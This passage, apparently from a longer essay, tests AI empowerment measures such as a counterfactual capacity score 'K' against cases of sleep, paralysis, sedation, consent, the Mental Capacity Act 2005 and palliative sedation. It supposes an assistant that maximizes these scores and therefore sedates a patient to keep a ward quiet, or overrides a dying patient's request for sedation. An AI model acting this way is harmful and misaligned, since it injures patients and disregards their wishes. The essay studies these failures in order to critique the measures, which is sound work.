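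The table compares the scores. The recovery-aware column uses Heitzig and Potham's power, with a discount factor of 0.99 a day, for a person who has 10 bits when awake and whose goals must all wait until she recovers.

| Person | Momentary score | Recovery-aware score | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 5.93 | 10 | 5.93 |
| Asleep for eight hours | 0 | 9.99 | 5.93 |
| Asleep, killed before waking | 0 | 0 | 5.93 |
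| Paralyzed, nerves regrow in six weeks | 0 | 8.78 | 0 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures give a defensible answer about the paralyzed patient because they describe different things. However, using K alone would be a serious failure, because the assistant would score her the same as a dead person and have no reason to protect her while she is paralyzed.

K also has a problem with the woman who is about to die, because her score stays perfect until the moment of death. If fire is approaching her bed, a greedy robot gains nothing under K by waking her until death is the next thing it predicts, and by then she may not have time to get out. A designer could give the robot a reason to wake her early by adding up K over time, so that every hour after her death counted as a loss of 5.93 bits. But the robot would still need to forecast fires, killers and the course of illnesses.

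### Why awake but not cured?

Nothing in the formula justifies choosing the condition "awake, undrugged and with the cast off" over others. A sleeping patient with a freshly broken leg in plaster scores zero as she is, 3.46 bits if we assume she is awake, and still 3.46 if we also assume the cast is off. If we assume the fracture is healed as well, she scores 5.93. Someone could defend any of these figures as her real capacity.

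Adding "cured" to the list of conditions would give every patient with a curable illness a healthy person's score, so an assistant in a hospital would gain nothing by helping to cure them. The conditions already on the list have the same problem. K gives an assistant no reason to wake a rested patient or remove a cast that is no longer needed, because K is already calculated as if the patient were awake and the cast were off.

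One way to tell whether a capacity is kept or lost is to ask, as the philosopher on AskPhilosophers does, whether the necessary structure is in place. A sleeping brain has the organization that arithmetic requires, while a broken bone cannot bear weight and a severed nerve cannot carry a signal. This test works for most of the cases above. It is unclear how to apply it when the fault is in how the brain is working, as in severe depression or the aversion to red candies, because the structure may be intact but the person cannot act.

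Accounts of rights also differ in which conditions they set aside. Tooley sets aside unconsciousness, emotional disturbance and conditioning, while Boonin bases ideal desires on several kinds of better circumstances. These choices may suit questions about what a person wants but still be wrong for measuring what she can do.

Measuring capacity as if the person were "undrugged" also causes problems. Some people with Parkinson's disease can walk well only because of their medicine, so they would score lower than they do in real life, and an assistant that used K would have no reason to bring them their pills. The designer could remove only the drugs that reduce capacity, but the same opioid may make one patient drowsy and let another get out of bed.

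The same question applies to the person's surroundings. If r(s) keeps the actual room, a locked door lowers the score, which gives the assistant a reason to open it. If r(s) puts everyone in an open field, the score depends more on the person's body and skills, but a prisoner scores as high as a free person with the same body and skills.

Romy Jaster's account of ability suggests a partial remedy. In its simple version, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to act. A measure could average the score over many situations so that the result did not depend on any single one, though someone would still have to say which situations are relevant.

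The most dangerous consequence is that a permanently sedated patient keeps K = 5.93, as long as the drug does no lasting damage. The assistant that loses c points for every bit the score falls would therefore lose nothing by sedating her, whatever the value of c. If she kept calling for help and it earned points for a quiet ward, it would have a reason to sedate her and keep her sedated. It would also lose nothing when the pump put her back under each time she started to wake. Deep sedation for months would eventually waste her muscles, but a five-step score would not include most of that loss.

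### Two patients and one drug

Suppose two equally healthy patients receive the same anesthetic for the same two hours. One wanted it and the other did not, but the staff would have given it to either patient regardless of what that patient said.

Every measure of capacity gives both patients the same score. Their momentary scores fall to zero together, and their totals over time lose the same amount. A recovery-aware measure cannot distinguish them because they have the same prospects of recovery, and both have K = 5.93 throughout. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts what a person could attain across all her possible goals, not whether she is getting what she wants.

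Calculating the score for the minutes before the injection helps only a little. At that point, a patient whose objection would stop the anesthetist still scores 5.39 bits, while one whom the staff would ignore already scores zero. The score can therefore show whether a patient could have refused, but not whether she agreed. The willing patient in this example had no power to refuse either, although she had no wish to do so.

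Tooley's test does distinguish them. It is based on what a person would want under reference conditions, instead of what she could do. The unwilling patient would object if she were conscious, which explains how the staff can wrong her while she feels nothing. The test has to be applied with some care, because a patient who became conscious halfway through an operation might want only to be unconscious again, and one who woke confused might refuse treatment she had carefully chosen the day before.

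Prior consent avoids much of this guesswork. The patient decides while she can still understand the operation, ask questions and say no, and her decision covers the period when she cannot decide. Consent also has limits that a capacity score lacks. A patient who agrees to have her gallbladder removed has not agreed to lose another organ, even if the surgeon could remove it without prolonging the anesthesia or reducing her later abilities.

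A sedated patient can change her mind if she is woken, which consent beforehand does not allow. Suppose someone agrees to a week of sedation, and staff wake her on each of six mornings to ask whether to stop. She can end the sedation on any of those mornings or let the week run its course, which makes seven possible results, or 2.81 bits. If nobody wakes her, she has one possible result and scores zero, although K is the same in both cases.

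Waking her may bring back the pain or distress that the sedation was meant to relieve, and it does little good if the staff ignore her answer. A patient who is paralyzed but aware during surgery is in a similar position. Her K is 5.93 and she may have consented to the operation, but she did not consent to being conscious for it, and she cannot tell anyone that she is.

### What the law does with a sleeping patient

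In the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, "capacity" means the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person lacks it if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. A woman with a leg in plaster has therefore lost none of this capacity, although her empowerment score has fallen by 2.47 bits.

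The Act presumes that people have capacity, and nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. Waking a sleeper to ask her is presumably such a step if the decision is important and cannot wait. Under the Act, making an unwise decision also does not show that a person lacks capacity. An assistant that overrode its user because she had chosen to give up some power would be doing what this principle forbids human carers to do.

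When a person lacks capacity, others must act in her best interests. They have to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity for the decision and, if so, when. A recovery-aware measure uses similar information, but the Act applies no discount for delay. An expected recovery can be a reason to leave a decision until the patient can make it herself. If she will wake this afternoon, a question about next month's treatment can wait until she does.

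Carers must also consider her past and present wishes, especially any relevant written statement she made while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision if she had capacity now. The last requirement is close to Tooley's conditional, but under the Act it is one of several considerations.

An advance decision has more force. It lets an adult with capacity refuse a specified treatment ahead of time, in case she later becomes unable to consent. If the refusal is valid and applies to the situation, it has the same effect as a refusal made with capacity when the question arises. In this respect the law treats an unconscious person much as Boonin does, as someone who still holds her earlier view.

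The conditions are fairly strict:

- The refusal does not apply while the person has capacity to decide for herself.
- It does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that she failed to anticipate circumstances that would have changed her mind.
- A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk.
- If there is doubt and someone asks a court to decide, staff may provide life-sustaining treatment in the meantime.

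A patient can use an advance decision only to refuse treatment. If she writes that she wants heavy sedation at the end of her life, that is a statement of wishes, which her doctors must consider but need not follow.

The Act also limits restraint. Carers who restrain a person without capacity are protected from liability only if they reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and if the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restraint includes restricting her movement even if she does not resist. Her ability to return to normal afterwards does not by itself justify restraint, so the Act can restrict harmless sedation that K would not penalize.

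### When nobody intends the patient to wake

Palliative sedation reduces a patient's consciousness to relieve suffering that other treatment cannot. *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that it precedes 10% to 18% of deaths among palliative care patients in Europe. Some of this sedation is light or lasts only a few hours, but some is deep and continues until death, so the patient never uses her remaining capacity again.

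*Palliative sedation*, a set of Swiss recommendations, reports that deep sedation until death was used in 4.7% of all deaths in Switzerland in 2001 and 17.5% in 2013. It warns that these figures may be too high because some survey respondents may have misunderstood the term.

The measures lead to opposite results here, and neither is acceptable. A recovery-aware measure scores the sedated patient at almost zero because she will not regain capacity, so an assistant that maximized it would resist her request even if she was in agony with only two days to live. K does not fall, so an assistant that used it would let the staff sedate her whether or not she had asked. The Act's question about whether capacity will return also has an odd answer, because in some patients capacity would return if the staff stopped the drug.

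Surges and colleagues developed their framework by asking experts to rate and revise draft statements. Of the 91 who agreed to take part, 66 completed the first round and 59 the second, and all 42 statements ended with high or very high agreement. This agreement shows what specialists consider good practice but is not evidence that patients do better. According to the framework, palliative sedation aims to relieve suffering, not to shorten life. Preston, a co-author, adds in workshop slides that palliative sedation lowers consciousness only until distress eases, whereas euthanasia uses lethal medication to cause death.

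Under the framework's test, professionals judge whether the suffering is untreatable, and the patient judges whether it is intolerable. The framework calls for consent from the patient or a legal representative, and according to the EAPC's summary, staff should adapt the consent process to how much the patient wants to know. The framework also recommends discussing sedation before the patient becomes too ill to decide.

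This guidance on palliative sedation treats being unable to interact as a real loss, even when the patient has chosen it. Staff should use the lowest dose that brings enough relief. Earlier in an illness, they should prefer temporary sedation, either to give the patient a rest or to cover the time until another treatment works. Except in emergencies at the end of life, they should plan to interrupt the sedation where possible and reassess with the patient. Deep sedation for moderate symptoms does not count as palliative sedation.

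A momentary score could help in choosing a dose. Suppose either of two doses would relieve a patient's pain enough, and she scores 1.5 bits on the lighter one and 1 bit on the heavier one. An assistant that chose the highest-scoring dose that brought enough relief would choose the lighter one, as the framework recommends. K is calculated as if the drug were absent, so it would be the same for both doses. The assistant would still have to ask the patient how much relief was enough before the drug left her unable to answer.
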